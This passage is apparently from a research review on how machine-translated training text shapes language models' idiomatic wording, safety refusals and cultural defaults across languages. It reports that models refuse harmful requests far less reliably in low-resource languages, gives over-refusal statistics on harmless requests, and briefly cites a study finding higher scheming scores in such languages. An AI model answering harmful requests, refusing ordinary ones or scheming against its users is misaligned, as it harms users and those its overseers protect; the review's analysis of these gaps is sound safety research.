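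Some models may not rely much on English. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, for every language tested. The study concludes that models process a question largely in the language of the prompt. But it measured whether answers were correct, which doesn't show whether they were worded naturally.

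### How tuning undoes idiomatic language

Kunz also tested the Swedish models before and after tuning them on instructions and answers machine-translated from English. The table shows how often each model favored the better sentence.

| Test | 8 billion parameters, before | After | 135 million parameters (English first), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic or translated phrasing | 82.1% | 59.7% | 69.4% | 50.0% |
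| Idioms with one word changed | 94.1% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 68.4% |
| Learners' mistakes in word choice | 90.2% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| Learners' other mistakes | 94.7% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 92.4% |

Tuning barely affected grammar, but on translated phrasing the larger model lost most of its advantage over guessing, and the smaller model lost all of it. The damage came early in tuning, so using fewer examples probably wouldn't prevent it. The translations for the small models weren't obviously bad. The translating model had instructions to write natural Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little that sounded translated.

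However, Kunz had no model tuned on native Swedish instructions for comparison. Native examples might also have moved the model away from idiomatic expressions, because chatbot answers are fairly formal and many of these expressions are more common in speech.

Results from other models suggest that tuning doesn't always have this effect. Kunz and colleagues found that the tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters did worse than the untuned one on the pairs from the book (60% compared with 71%) but slightly better on the subtitles (58% compared with 55%). EuroLLM, a European model with 9 billion parameters, did slightly better on both after tuning.

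The best-controlled evidence about tuning comes from a study of translation, *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators marked unnatural passages in a widely used set of tuning examples. They marked more than a fifth of the text in 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues then tuned Llama 3.1 on three versions of the data: the original translations, new translations by GPT-4, and the original translations after GPT-4 had polished them.

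The translators ranked the resulting models from 1 (most natural) to 3. For English to Chinese, the model trained on polished examples averaged 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the original examples and 2.2 for GPT-4's new translations. For German to English, the averages were 1.7, 2.3 and 2.0. The model trained on the original examples wrote that some guitar amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", translating a German verb literally, while the one trained on polished examples wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

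Only the tuning data differed between these models, so it must have caused the difference in how natural they sounded. Tuning on new translations by GPT-4 helped much less than tuning on translations it had polished, so the gain didn't come simply from copying a stronger model. Li and colleagues leave open how much pretraining contributes. They also tested only translation, where the model is given a foreign sentence it can copy from.

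The evidence favors translated training text as the main cause of translation traces, and each translated example probably does more harm in tuning than in pretraining. The evidence is weaker for the idea that the traces arise because models process other languages partly through English, since nobody has connected such processing to unnatural wording. We still can't tell how much pretraining and tuning each contributed to the traces in Gemini's German, because Google hasn't published the text it used at either stage.

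### Yiddish vocabulary as a test case

Words of Hebrew and Aramaic origin are an unusually clear marker of native Yiddish, because translation software tends to replace them with Germanic or international words. Katz and colleagues had already counted these words on web pages. To measure how often language models use them, they had two models translate 5,287 English sentences, mostly from works of literature, for which a native Yiddish version existed. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and MameLoshnLM, which they made by training the same Llama model on a further 5.7 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 92% were Yiddish, mainly from digitized books, and the rest were English.

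| Text | Hebrew-origin share of content words | Compared with native text of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Native web pages | 10.2% | 100% |
| Machine-translated web pages | 3.6% | 35% |
| Native versions of the test sentences | 6.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1's translations | 1.6% | 26% |
| MameLoshnLM's translations | 4.7% | 76% |

The last column matters because native web pages contain more Hebrew-origin words than the test sentences do, so the percentages in the middle column aren't directly comparable.

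Llama used Hebrew-origin words such as "Torah" and "Israel", but it often replaced ordinary ones. It tended to choose a Germanic word for "family" where the native version had "mishpokhe". For "perhaps" and "almost", which have no simple Germanic equivalent, it often rephrased the sentence. The usual automatic score for translation quality hardly reflects these changes, since it correlated only weakly (0.23) with the number of expected Hebrew-origin words in a translation.

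This pattern fits well with the models imitating their training text. Llama was the base model, without instruction tuning, so tuning on translated instructions can't be the cause. MameLoshnLM started from Llama's weights, so it inherited any leaning towards English, but training mainly on native Yiddish nearly tripled its use of Hebrew-origin words.

But Llama uses Hebrew-origin words even less than it would if it simply imitated its training data. In the Yiddish part of the mC4 corpus, native and machine-translated pages together average about 7.5% Hebrew-origin words, or 73% of the native rate. A model that reproduced this mixture should be close to 73%, but Llama uses them at 26% of the native rate, which is lower than even the machine-translated pages. Llama's own corpus may have contained more machine translation than mC4, but no amount of it would explain a rate below that of machine-translated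 text.

Part of the answer may be that Llama was translating. The Swedish results show that an English sentence in the prompt makes models favor literal wording, and such a sentence gives them little reason to use a Hebrew-origin word.

Llama may also be weak in Yiddish and fill the gaps with German, a related language that it handles much better. Its grammar test results support this: when the models had to give the dictionary form of 236 past participles, Llama got 5% right and MameLoshnLM got 51%. If so, the missing words come from a lack of Yiddish text of any kind, and machine-translated pages may have little to do with it.

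MameLoshnLM's improvement doesn't show where translation traces come from, because the extra training did several things at once. It gave the model far more Yiddish, nearly all of it native and most of it from books, which probably suited the literary test sentences. It may also have changed how the model processes the language internally.

A second model trained on the same amount of machine-translated Yiddish would help separate these causes. If imitation is the main cause, its share of Hebrew-origin words should end up around 2%, which is 35% of the native rate. If Llama mostly lacked practice, the share should rise much further, even though the practice text was translated.

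### Why Greek and Pashto look less translated

Valentini and colleagues found that the classifiers flagged less of the models' text as translated in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. If models imitate their training data, the opposite should happen, because Thompson and colleagues found that languages with less data tend to have a larger share of machine-translated web text.

The Pashto result may come from the design of the test. The native examples were the first ten sentences of Wikipedia articles, and the models also had to write the first ten sentences of an article. The human translations were ten-sentence passages from anywhere in an article. So the classifier could have learned to recognize article openings, which would make the models' texts look native. It also missed 17 to 22% of the passages that Gemini and Llama had translated into Pashto, which made it weaker than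 the German classifier.

The Greek result is harder to explain away, because the texts came from the European Parliament, as in German, and the classifier caught 92 to 100% of the models' translations. Valentini and colleagues offer three possible reasons for it. Models' training data may contain less translated Greek text, because English is more often paired with German or Spanish in collections of translations. Greek word order is very flexible, so an English order may stand out less. And German and Spanish are closer to English, which may make English patterns harder for a model to avoid.

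The first of these conflicts with the findings of Thompson and colleagues only if the share of translated text is what matters. German could have a smaller share of translated text than Greek but much more in total, and much of that text may be of higher quality. The Greek classifier learned from professional translations of speeches, so it might not recognize the traces a model picks up from badly translated shopping sites.

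Each language also has its own classifier, with its own dividing line between native and translated text, so a difference between German and Greek could partly reflect where those lines fall. Comparing models' text with human text within one language is more reliable than ranking languages.

Valentini and colleagues propose testing models whose pretraining data is public. The pairs of models that Idahl and colleagues trained on native or translated text would be a good start, because they include Spanish, for which a classifier already exists. If models' Spanish looks translated mainly because they imitate translated pretraining text, the classifier should flag much more of the text from the model trained on translations. If it flags both about equally, imitation can't be the main cause.

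## Does polluted training data weaken safety in some languages?

It might, but nobody seems to have tested this. Chatbots have often refused harmful requests less reliably in languages with little text, and these languages also tend to have the largest shares of machine-translated text. Indirect evidence points more to the shortage of text and to English-focused safety training as causes than to poor text quality.

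### How large the gap is

After pretraining, developers give a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models from 2024 in 23 languages. In languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests. In languages below 0.1%, such as Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba, they refused 43.9%. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in these languages, so they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

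Newer models vary much more. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested models with 200 harmful requests in English and translated variants, covering 60 languages in all. They also tested harmless requests with similar wording, and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers, English originals | Unsafe answers, translated variants | Harmless requests refused |
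|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus (70 billion) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, since 8.5% of the English requests is only 17. But a second test with 500 other requests showed a similar pattern for Olmo (2.8% and 10.7%), Apertus (3.2% and 14.2%) and Qwen (0.0% and 0.3%).

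These results make it unlikely that polluted text is the whole explanation. Olmo and Apertus did worse in nearly every language, including ones with plenty of native text. Qwen3.5 has almost no gap, although its developers presumably had access to much the same web text. They may have cleaned it better, or just done more safety training in other languages.

Human scoring supports the same conclusion. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes of two open models in ten languages. Safety was within about 10 to 15% of the English level in every language. But in Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. Much of that difference must come from something other than the state of the Swahili web.

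### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a direct test, which would vary the share of translated or template text in pretraining, give every model the same safety training, and then count refusals in each language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 papers and mentions no such test. Most of the studies that look for a cause attribute weaker safety in some languages to models having seen too little text in those languages during pretraining.

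The closest study, *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), tested translation systems. A German–English system pretrained on real text used toxic terms more often than the sentences it was translating did. Disguising words in the pretraining text reduced the toxicity, and disguising more of them reduced it further. So pretraining text can affect how toxic a system's output is. But the experiment didn't compare native text with translations, and a translation system doesn't have to decide whether to refuse a request.

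There isn't even indirect evidence about template text. It could conceivably help safety, because leftover assistant text includes refusals. If most of these are in English, a model would train on some extra refusals in English and very few in Hausa. This is a guess, and the effect would probably be tiny compared with that of safety training.

### Too little text for safety training to build on

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that the problem starts in pretraining. The study compared how often Llama 2 gave harmful answers to harmful requests in five languages with plenty of text and five with little, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. It left out answers that were irrelevant or made no sense.

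| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful answers, much text | Harmful answers, little text |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained on translated examples of safe answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Then trained with a model that scores answers | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The gap appeared because safety training worked less well in the smaller languages. There was almost no gap beforehand, so the model hadn't simply picked up worse behavior from text in those languages. Shen and colleagues had balanced their safety examples across languages, so they concluded that the cause was probably too little pretraining text in the smaller ones.

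Balancing the number of examples doesn't balance their quality, though. A translation model produced all the non-English examples, and its Igbo was probably worse than its French. The model that scored answers picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in the larger languages and 49.4% in the smaller ones (guessing gives 50%). The scoring model may have been too weak in Igbo to judge the answers, but translations that blurred the difference between a harmful answer and a safe one would have caused the same failure.

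Shen and colleagues also tried a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. After the same safety training, the rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower in both the smaller and the larger languages. The gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points, so this is weak evidence that more text would close it. The researchers describe the added text as translation data, so we can also learn little about native text from this comparison.

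Aziz and colleagues studied their models' internal activity to find out why the models fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages. Using only languages with plenty of text, they averaged a model's activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a pattern for harmfulness. They then scored each request by how strongly it activated this pattern. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model usually failed to refuse. But harmful requests in the smallest languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model refuses.

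This counts against the idea that bad text leaves a model unable to recognize harm in these languages. It doesn't explain why the signal is weaker, which could be due to scarce text, poor text or safety training mostly in English. But it suggests a way to fix the problem without a cleaner corpus. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to adjust the pattern while the model was running. In the six smallest languages, the difference between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

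### Safety examples that software translated

Machine translation can also damage safety training itself. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, translated 10,000 English safety examples into Hausa with Google Translate, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. Their work included restoring harmful meaning that the software had softened. A model trained on softened examples could learn to refuse requests that aren't harmful, or fail to recognize ones that are.

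In their experiment, however, adding the uncorrected translations helped. A Qwen model trained only on the 3,000 corrected examples refused 40.5% of harmless requests, while one trained on all 10,000 examples refused 24.5% and wrote better Hausa when refusing. The second model had over three times as many examples, so the result doesn't show that correction is pointless. A fair test would compare the 3,000 corrected examples with the same 3,000 before correction.

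The experiment can't show which version is safer either, since every model refused all 500 harmful requests. That includes the original model, which wrote 96.2% of its refusals in poor Hausa and often failed to engage with the request at all. A model that barely writes a language can look perfectly safe in it, so a refusal rate needs a measure of usefulness next to it. Another language model did all the scoring, and we don't know whether Hausa speakers would agree with its scores.

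Neuwinger and colleagues provide stronger evidence that translated safety examples can work. They replaced the harmful terms in English requests with blanks, had a model translate the remaining text into 43 other languages, and filled the blanks directly in each language. They then trained several models on refusals of these requests and on helpful answers to harmless versions. The share of unsafe answers fell from 10.3% to 1.4% for the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Apertus and from 21.5% to 2.9% for a small Olmo model. The gains were almost as large in languages that weren't in the safety training.

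That is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining sets a firm limit on safety in small languages. Neuwinger and colleagues had better translations and newer models than Shen and colleagues did, and other models checked the examples. But their test requests came from the same process as the training requests, which probably makes the result look better than it is. After the training, the Olmo model also refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%, and it got worse at math. The true rise in refusals may be somewhat smaller, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless request was harmless.

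Refusals learned from English examples alone don't reliably carry over to other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found this in tests across 12 European languages, though large models did better than small ones. Many of these languages have plenty of native text, so polluted pretraining data isn't needed to explain a gap.

### Toxic language added, lost and left in

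A translation can be more toxic than its source. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) machine-translated 472,991 English sentences about people into 164 languages, then checked the translations against lists of insults, slurs and obscenities. The French version of "I love being chubby", for example, contained a vulgar word that matched nothing in the English. The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0 to 5% across languages and was below 1% in all but 13 of them.

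Most of the languages with the highest rates of added toxicity had little data, including Luo, Yoruba and Tok Pisin. Added toxicity did not correlate with translation quality (−0.06), so removing only the clumsiest translations from a corpus might not remove the toxic ones. The sentences were also meant to provoke such errors, and Costa-jussà and colleagues found lower rates on ordinary formal text. Machine-translated web pages probably add few insults to a corpus compared with what people write themselves.

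The study didn't count toxicity lost in translation, as happened in Hausa. Some modern translation systems make this loss more likely, because language models with safety training sometimes decline to translate toxic text, according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025). A corpus full of translations that leave out toxicity would contain less abuse, but a model trained on it might also get less practice recognizing abuse in that language. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

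Toxicity filters may leave more harmful text in smaller languages. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, covered 17 languages in 2024, but not Hausa, Swahili or Yoruba (*PolygloToxicityPrompts*, 2024). The filter for Apertus's pretraining data covered only nine languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces a detector for 1,600 languages, so limited coverage is becoming less of an obstacle.

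Missing filters probably don't explain the refusal gap. If unfiltered text made a model more willing to help with harmful requests, the effect should be visible before safety training, but Shen and colleagues found a difference of only three points at that stage. Swearing is also a different failure from helping with a crime, so a model could learn insults from its corpus and still refuse to explain how to commit fraud.

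### How translated text might help

Translated text might even make a model safer by tying a language more closely to English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that the internal pattern behind refusals is nearly the same in many languages. When they strengthened the English pattern in Gemma 2, the model stopped answering harmful requests in most of the 14 languages they tested. Yoruba was the exception, where the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 58% to 28%.

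Wang and colleagues think models still fail in other languages because their internal representations of harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated than in English. This can't fully explain the failures in Yoruba. By their own measure, Llama 3.1 separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

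Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with a Qwen model and three more languages. The model answered 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, and strengthening the English pattern cut this to 1%. The share fell only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. A pattern calculated from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language. The English pattern therefore works best in languages where the model already refuses fairly often.

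If a model represents a request in Tajik much as it represents the same request in English, its English safety training should carry over better. Some support comes from a 2026 method by Yuyan Bu and others, described in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. The method trains a model to represent the same request similarly in different languages, and it improved safety without any example answers in the target languages.

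Translated web pages are less likely to have this effect because a crawl usually separates them from their originals. As with learning to translate, a developer probably has a better chance of improving refusals by deliberately pairing translations with their originals than by leaving translated casino pages in the corpus.

### Why comparing languages can't settle it

If models refused harmful requests less often in languages with a larger share of machine-translated text, that alone would not show that the translated text was the cause. Those languages also have the least text of any kind, and they tend to have the weakest translation systems, which produce both the safety examples and the test questions. These two factors would lead to much the same result even if translated text were harmless.

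Aziz and colleagues grouped languages by the amount of text in Common Crawl, so their results can't separate the effects of quantity and quality. Comparing languages with equal amounts of text but different shares of translated text would help, but this isn't possible yet because hardly anyone has measured those shares.

The same problem affects research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports that models score higher on scheming in languages with little text. It suggests that safety training may carry over badly to these languages, or that the translated test instructions may have lost some of their meaning.

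### An experiment that would separate the causes

The experiment needs a language with enough native text that researchers can decide how much of it a model sees. Swedish would work. They could pretrain models with about two billion parameters on the same English text plus 100 million, one billion or ten billion tokens of Swedish. At each size, there would be three versions of the Swedish text:

- native Swedish pages
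- the same pages, translated into English and back by an older system
- English pages on similar subjects, translated into Swedish by that system

All models would then get identical safety training. One round would use only English examples, to test whether refusals carry over to Swedish. Another would add examples written by Swedish speakers, so that translation errors in the safety data couldn't affect the result.

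| Main cause | What the refusals should look like |
|---|---|
| Too little text | They improve as the amount of Swedish grows, about equally for native and translated text |
| Poor text | Models trained on native pages do better than those trained on the same pages after translation, at every size |
| A closer tie to English helps | Models trained on pages translated from English do best, mainly after safety training in English |

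A further comparison would be closer to what developers of models for small languages face. One model would be trained on 100 million tokens of native Swedish, and another on the same text plus 900 million tokens of translated text. If the second model refuses harmful requests more reliably, deleting translated pages from a small corpus could make a model less safe. The same comparison could test template text by adding boilerplate and leftover assistant text instead of translations.

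Swedish speakers should write the test requests and score the answers without knowing which model produced them. Vij and colleagues found that a judge model's labels differed from people's 18.9% of the time in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, which is enough to hide a moderate effect. The scorers should mark each answer as a refusal, help, or nonsense, so that a model with poor Swedish isn't counted as safe.

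Safety tests should also score answers to harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to kill weeds, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get the best score. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that safety training made answers to such requests less useful, and that the drop was larger in most of the other languages tested than in English.

With 500 harmful requests per model, two equally safe models could easily differ by two or three points by chance, so each version needs several training runs. Swedish is also closely related to English, so refusals may carry over unusually well. A second series in Thai would show whether the result holds for a language more distant from English.

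## Values and cultural assumptions carried over by translation

Training on translated text can fill a model's writing with names and customs from the culture the text came from. The clearest evidence comes from very small Arabic models trained on translated English stories. It's much less certain that translated web pages change the values a model expresses, because most studies of values compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides their share of translated text.

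### Knowledge, defaults and stated values

Studies of culture in language models often conflate cultural knowledge, default associations and stated values. Cultural knowledge is what a model can correctly report about a culture, such as what Egyptians eat to break the fast in Ramadan. Default associations are the details it supplies when it isn't asked about culture, such as the name of a character in a story. Stated values are its answers to questions like whether divorce is acceptable. A model could answer many questions about Egyptian food correctly and still have the characters eat lasagna in every story it writes in Arabic.

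Researchers often test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, like the Norwegian quizzes on which models trained on native text did better. These are easy to score, but a wrong answer may only mean that the model misunderstood the language. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that Arabic-focused and multilingual models did much better on cultural common sense in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, than in dialect. Proprietary models did about equally well in both. Some apparent gaps in cultural knowledge therefore probably come from trouble with dialect.

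Researchers can measure a model's default associations by comparing the probabilities it gives to, say, Arab and Western dishes in the same sentence. This needs no judge, but the result depends on which dishes they choose and on how common or ambiguous the dishes' names are.

Stated values are the hardest to measure. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models to imagine surveying random people about topics such as work, family and religion. They compared the share of imagined people in favor with the share in real surveys. When they varied the prompt's wording, the models' answers were much less consistent than those of resampled groups of real respondents, which correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. A model's answers can therefore match Danish opinion more closely in one run than in the next. The method also measures the model's estimate of what people believe,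 which is again partly cultural knowledge.

### What models fill in when they write Arabic

The best-known study of defaults, *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), collected about 20,000 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, places and similar items. It also collected 628 sentences from Arabic social media, each with one such item blanked out. In 250 of the sentences, the context clearly calls for an Arab item, as when someone praises their own Arab cooking and says what they made today. In the other 378, an item from either culture would fit.

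For each sentence, they compared every Arab item $a_i$ in a sample of $N$ with every Western item $b_j$ in a sample of $M$, and counted how often the model found the Western one more likely:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{N M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j) > P(a_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A good model should score close to 0 on a sentence that calls for an Arab item.

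| Model | Languages in training | Arab context | Neutral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBERT | Arabic | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| BLOOM | 46 languages | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not disclosed | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Naous and colleagues describe these results as a Western bias, which fits BLOOM and GPT-3.5. ARBERT and JAIS, however, score close to 50%, which means they have almost no overall preference. Their failure is that context barely changes their scores, which are almost the same for a sentence about Arab cooking as for a neutral one. Most models did better when the prompt began with a few Arab examples, so they had learned some of the right associations but didn't use them without those examples.

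The models also wrote stories about characters with Arab or Western names. Arab characters were more often described as "poor", and their stories repeatedly began with the character's birth into a poor and modest family. Naous and colleagues didn't trace this stereotype to any particular text. All 16 models in the study were already trained, so comparing them can't show what caused their differences.

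### Tracing the defaults to training text

To look for a cause, Naous and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six Arabic corpora. The models do little more than count phrases, predicting each word from the three before it. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, followed by those trained on international news and on a web crawl. The models trained on local news and tweets were the least Western.

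This part of the study does vary the training text, and it shows that the corpora differ, but not that translation is the reason. Naous and colleagues suggest that machine translation could explain the result for the web crawl, citing Thompson and colleagues, but they didn't check how much of the crawl was translated. They attribute Wikipedia's score to its many Arabic articles on Western topics. Almost half of the international news came from non-local sources such as the BBC, CNN and Reuters. Arabic text about Western subjects makes Western names more frequent even when it isn't translated.

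A small additional test measured the effect of translated phrasing. Arabic speakers often leave out the pronoun "I" because the verb already shows it, while English speakers rarely can. Removing the pronoun from the neutral sentences made them less like English, and the Western score fell for eight of ten multilingual models. But it fell by more than 0.6 points for only two of them (BLOOM by 3.9 and GPT-3.5 by 1.4), and mT5's score rose by 2.6. English-like wording seems to matter much less than what the training text is about.

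Researchers can trace defaults more directly when a model's training data is public. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced OLMo-7B's answers about food and clothing in 110 cultures to its pretraining data. The model gave more items it had memorized as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and it gave none for some rare cultures. It also tended to name extremely common items whatever the culture. This links defaults to how often cultures and items appear in the training data, but the study didn't vary the training data or separate translated text from native text.

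But frequency can't explain everything. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, built a larger collection with every item in both Arabic and English, and asked trained models to pick out the dish, name or place in a passage. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 95.6% of Western places but 80.7% of Arab ones. In English translations of the same passages, it found 99.9% of the Western places and 98.6% of the Arab ones.

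The main problem was ambiguity. The name of the dish makloube is also the Arabic word for "flipped", while "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has only one meaning. Accuracy dropped for Arab items that appeared more than a million times in mC4, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Many of these items were also ordinary words. The models also had trouble with items that were common words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script, and with ambiguous names that the model processes as a single token. Adding more Arabic text or removing translations wouldn't necessarily fix this.

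When a sentence called for an Arab item, most of the models also chose one more reliably in English than in Arabic. This is evidence against the idea that English text simply makes models more Western, which would predict worse results in English. The models may just be better at using context in their strongest language, but the result shows that a model can default to Western items in Arabic and still have decent knowledge of Arab culture.

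### Two million stories about Tim

Boughorbel, Parvez and Hawasly (2024), in *Improving Language Models Trained on Translated Data with Continual Pre-Training*, trained models with 1 to 33 million parameters on children's stories translated from English into Arabic. They used TinyStories, a collection of 2.2 million stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for three- and four-year-olds. They translated the stories with NLLB, an open translation system, and deliberately chose a medium-quality version of it.

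The translations kept English names such as Tim, so the models trained on them gave their own characters English names. The models also put "said Tim" after the quotation, as is common in English, whereas Arabic puts it before.

To correct this, the researchers had Command R+, a much larger model, write 20,000 new stories directly in Arabic, for about $100. These amounted to 1% of the original data. After further training on them, the largest model improved slightly in the judgment of GPT-4, which scored its completions of 44 story openings from 0 to 10:

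| Quality | Translated stories only | With the new stories |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 6.83 | 7.08 |
| Creativity | 7.01 | 7.21 |
| Consistency | 7.20 | 7.26 |

These gains are small enough to be chance, and none of the three scores measures culture. The evidence about names comes from another model of the same size. Boughorbel and colleagues identified patterns in its internal activity and checked whether each made English or Arabic first names more likely. Before the correction, many patterns strongly favored one set of names, mostly the English ones, but afterward only one did. They also saw the shift in the model's stories, but they don't report how often each kind of name appeared.

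The experiment shows that translated text can set a model's defaults and that a small amount of better text can change them. It doesn't show what happens in a normal corpus, which also contains native stories with Arabic names. The experiment didn't include a model trained on two million native Arabic stories, and the "better" text came from another language model, which has its own defaults. The new stories also came last in training, which gave them an advantage.

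Names are also the easiest case, because a good translation is supposed to keep them. Idahl and colleagues warn that the names, places and cultural knowledge in an English page stay tied to the English-speaking world after translation, a problem that a better translation system won't solve.

### Surveys of models in different languages

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared four finished models with people in Egypt and the United States. The comparison used 30 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and 303 pairs of respondents, one from each country, matched on age, sex, education and other traits. Each model received a description of each respondent and had to answer as that person would.

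All four models' answers matched the Americans' answers better than the Egyptians'. Two of the models are built on LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2-Chat was trained mainly on English, and other researchers made AceGPT-Chat by training LLaMA-2 further on Arabic and English. The table shows how well their answers matched each group's, with 100 as a perfect match and partial credit for near misses.

| Respondents and prompt language | LLaMA-2-Chat | AceGPT-Chat |
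|---|---|---|
| Egyptians, Arabic | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Egyptians, English | 48.0 | 46.2 |
| Americans, Arabic | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| Americans, English | 63.9 | 54.6 |

The AceGPT comparison is the closest the survey studies come to varying the training text. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that more Arabic data brings a model closer to Egyptian views. But AceGPT's agreement with American respondents fell by about 10 points, while its agreement with Egyptian respondents rose by fewer than five, and only in Arabic. The scores also leave out every question on which the paired American and Egyptian respondents agreed, so a model could move closer to the Egyptian answers just by giving fewer American ones, without learning anything about Egypt. AceGPT was also further tuned on Arabic instructions, so the change may not come from pretraining text at all.

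Rystrøm and colleagues compared finished models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They counted a model as US-centric if its answers matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak the language. All six models were US-centric in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The highest correlation with any population's opinion was only about 0.4. A model's general skill in a language didn't reliably predict how well it matched local opinion, but the consistency of its answers did.

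They reasoned that if a model expressed local values in Danish or Dutch, this would suggest the values came from pretraining text, while American values would suggest they came from tuning done mostly in English. Translated web pages undermine this test because pretraining could also push a model toward American answers if some of the Danish text was translated from English.

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), the oldest of these studies, examines models' moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The researchers put verbs into questions such as "Should I smile at someone?" and found the direction in a model's internal numbers that best separates good actions from bad ones, which let them score any sentence along that direction. The scores agreed well with people's ratings of short phrases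 (correlations of 0.74 to 0.86). But on a standard questionnaire about moral principles, no model's pattern of answers matched the average answers from any country.

Some of the apparent moral differences were misinterpretations. The encoder XLM-R rated the German for "pure poison" as good, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift", which looks like the English word. It rated "I'll strangle you" as very good in German and bad in English, for no obvious reason. If a model misinterprets a sentence, a difference in its scores between languages is weak evidence of different values.

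Hämmerl and colleagues also tested a version of XLM-R that other researchers had trained on sentences paired with their translations in many languages. Its moral scores were almost the same in every language, and matched each other more closely than any model's scores matched people's. This suggests that training on translations can erase differences between languages. But that training explicitly pushed translated sentences toward the same internal representation, which ordinary pretraining on a web crawl doesn't do. The two versions of XLM-R also differed in other ways, so the comparison wasn't controlled.

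### Do translated advice pages import an outlook?

Suppose the advice in the article on winning respect at work is to contradict your boss in meetings. The Javanese copy keeps that advice, though many Javanese readers might find such behavior rude. If a large part of the Javanese web consists of such pages, a model could learn that this is the kind of advice people give in Javanese.

Some evidence supports the idea that translated text carries cultural values into models. Machine translation makes up a large share of the web in at least some small languages, and sentences that exist in many languages are more often conversation and opinion. The experiment with children's stories shows that a model can pick up names from the source culture. But nobody in these studies trained a model on translated advice and then tested its values. The translated pages also don't all have an English outlook.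 The Slovak health articles seem to come from Russian, and the Yiddish pages were mostly about topics such as gambling and games, which probably teach a model little about social values such as how to treat a boss.

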